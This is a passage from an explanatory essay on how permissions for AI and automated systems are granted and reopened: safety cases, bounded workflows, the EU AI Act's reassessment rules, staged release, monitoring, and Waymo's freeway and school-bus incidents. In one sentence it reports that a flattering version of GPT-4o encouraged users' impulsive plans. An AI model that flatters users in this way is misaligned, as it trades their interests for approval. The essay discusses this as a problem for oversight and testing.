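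Safety cases also don't settle how much risk is acceptable. One expert interviewed by Song and colleagues used them but still found it difficult to say what "safe enough" meant. Two others said that established safety methods were harder to apply to complex learned systems, particularly when they had to justify their choice of scenarios. Mukundan and colleagues say that completing the template for their Validity Case provides no assurance by itself, a criticism that could be made of any safety case. They want reviewers to have relevant expertise, access to the evidence and independence from the institution. They also warn against combining everything into one score, because strong evidence on one point could hide a serious weakness on another.

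### Whether a general-purpose model can have a domain

A car can check its position against a map, but a chatbot accepts whatever a user types. Mukundan and colleagues argue that this affects what developers can claim about probabilities. Defining a probability distribution over all possible messages doesn't show that future messages will follow it. What a user writes next depends on the user's choices, the model's last reply, the interface and the task. Without good reason to expect future use to resemble the test, an average test score doesn't guarantee future performance.

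They think a bounded workflow may provide such a reason. The clinic's past messages show what kinds of request it receives, and its procedures can keep other kinds away from the drafting system. For open-ended use, they would accept narrower claims based on tests of particular scenarios.

OpenAI's deployment simulations suggest that the difference is one of degree. Some of the forecasts were accurate even though users could type anything, so real traffic can be regular enough for some predictions without restrictions on the task. But other forecasts were far off, and all of them concerned one company's chat product. A new tool or a new group of users could remove the regularity that the accurate forecasts relied on.

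A licence for a general-purpose model would also have to name the harness, meaning the product built around the model, because the model's behaviour depends on it, as GPT-5.2's did inside DrugAgent. Limits on a model's permissions are stronger than limits on topics, which require the model or a filter to recognise when a conversation has reached a forbidden topic. If the software gives a model no access to payments, the model can't transfer money even if it misreads the conversation.

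Limiting a model's tools doesn't prevent harm that comes from what it says. The flattering version of GPT-4o encouraged people's impulsive plans without needing any special permissions. A company that offers a chatbot for any purpose can't enforce limits on some of its uses, so it has to rely on broad testing and close monitoring for those.

### When a change should reopen the permission

The European Union's AI Act also ties approval to stated conditions. The provider of a high-risk system must assess whether the system complies with the Act for its intended purpose, which includes the specific context and conditions of use. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. These duties do not apply yet, because amendments that took effect in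 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A change of purpose is fairly easy to notice. The clinic would know if it began to use its drafting system for diagnosis. But if it fine-tunes the model on its own letters to improve the tone, the purpose stays the same, and nobody can tell whether the change affects compliance without rerunning at least some of the tests. Waymo's August release was a change of this kind. A safer rule is to rerun a core set of tests after every change to the model, its instructions or its tools, and the full set whenever the core results change or the system becomes able to take new kinds of action.

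Tests run after a system is changed should cover everything the licence permits, including functions the developers didn't mean to change. Retesting will still miss some faults, so developers also use staged release, monitoring and fallbacks, though Waymo's experience shows that each of these has limits.

| Measure | What it can do | What happened at Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting | Find a fault before the public meets it | The August release reached the public with the fault |
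| Staged release | Expose fewer people while evidence builds up | The fix went out in stages, but incidents continued |
| Monitoring | Find faults that testing missed | The fix was complete eight weeks after the first known case |
| Fallback | Limit harm in conditions nobody covered | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer, and cars blocked streets in a power cut |

Each stage of a release has to be large enough for rare faults to appear and has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was in effect a staged release, but it measured whether users liked the answers.

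Monitoring prevents harm only if someone can act on the results. Waymo's safety committee approved the software fix on 30 October, more than five weeks after the first known case, and the taxis kept running in the meantime. Mukundan and colleagues recommend that the institution name in advance who can suspend use. OpenAI suspended its long-running model when monitoring revealed problems, but that was easier because only a limited group inside the company was using it.

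### The cost of strict and loose limits

Strict limits take away benefits, which may include safety. Without freeways, Waymo's rides may be slower and more expensive. If its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, then moving a trip from a Waymo to a human driver makes a serious crash 20 times as likely. This is a strong argument against suspending the whole service, but a weaker one for letting the cars back onto freeways, because the 95% is an average over all of Waymo's driving and may not hold near roadworks.

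Loose limits can also hurt the company's business. Waymo returned to the freeways in July after making corrections it believed were sufficient. When the problem recurred, Waymo lost access to every freeway in California and suspended freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix and Miami.

Good evidence about where a system fails allows a narrower restriction. If school buses in Austin load and unload for two hours each morning and two each afternoon, the pause that the district requested would have covered 20 of the 168 hours in a school week, or about 12%. The share of income lost could have been larger, since those may be busy hours. There is good reason not to leave the decision to Waymo alone, because the pause would have burdened the company and its passengers, while the risk of continuing fell on the children getting on and off the buses.
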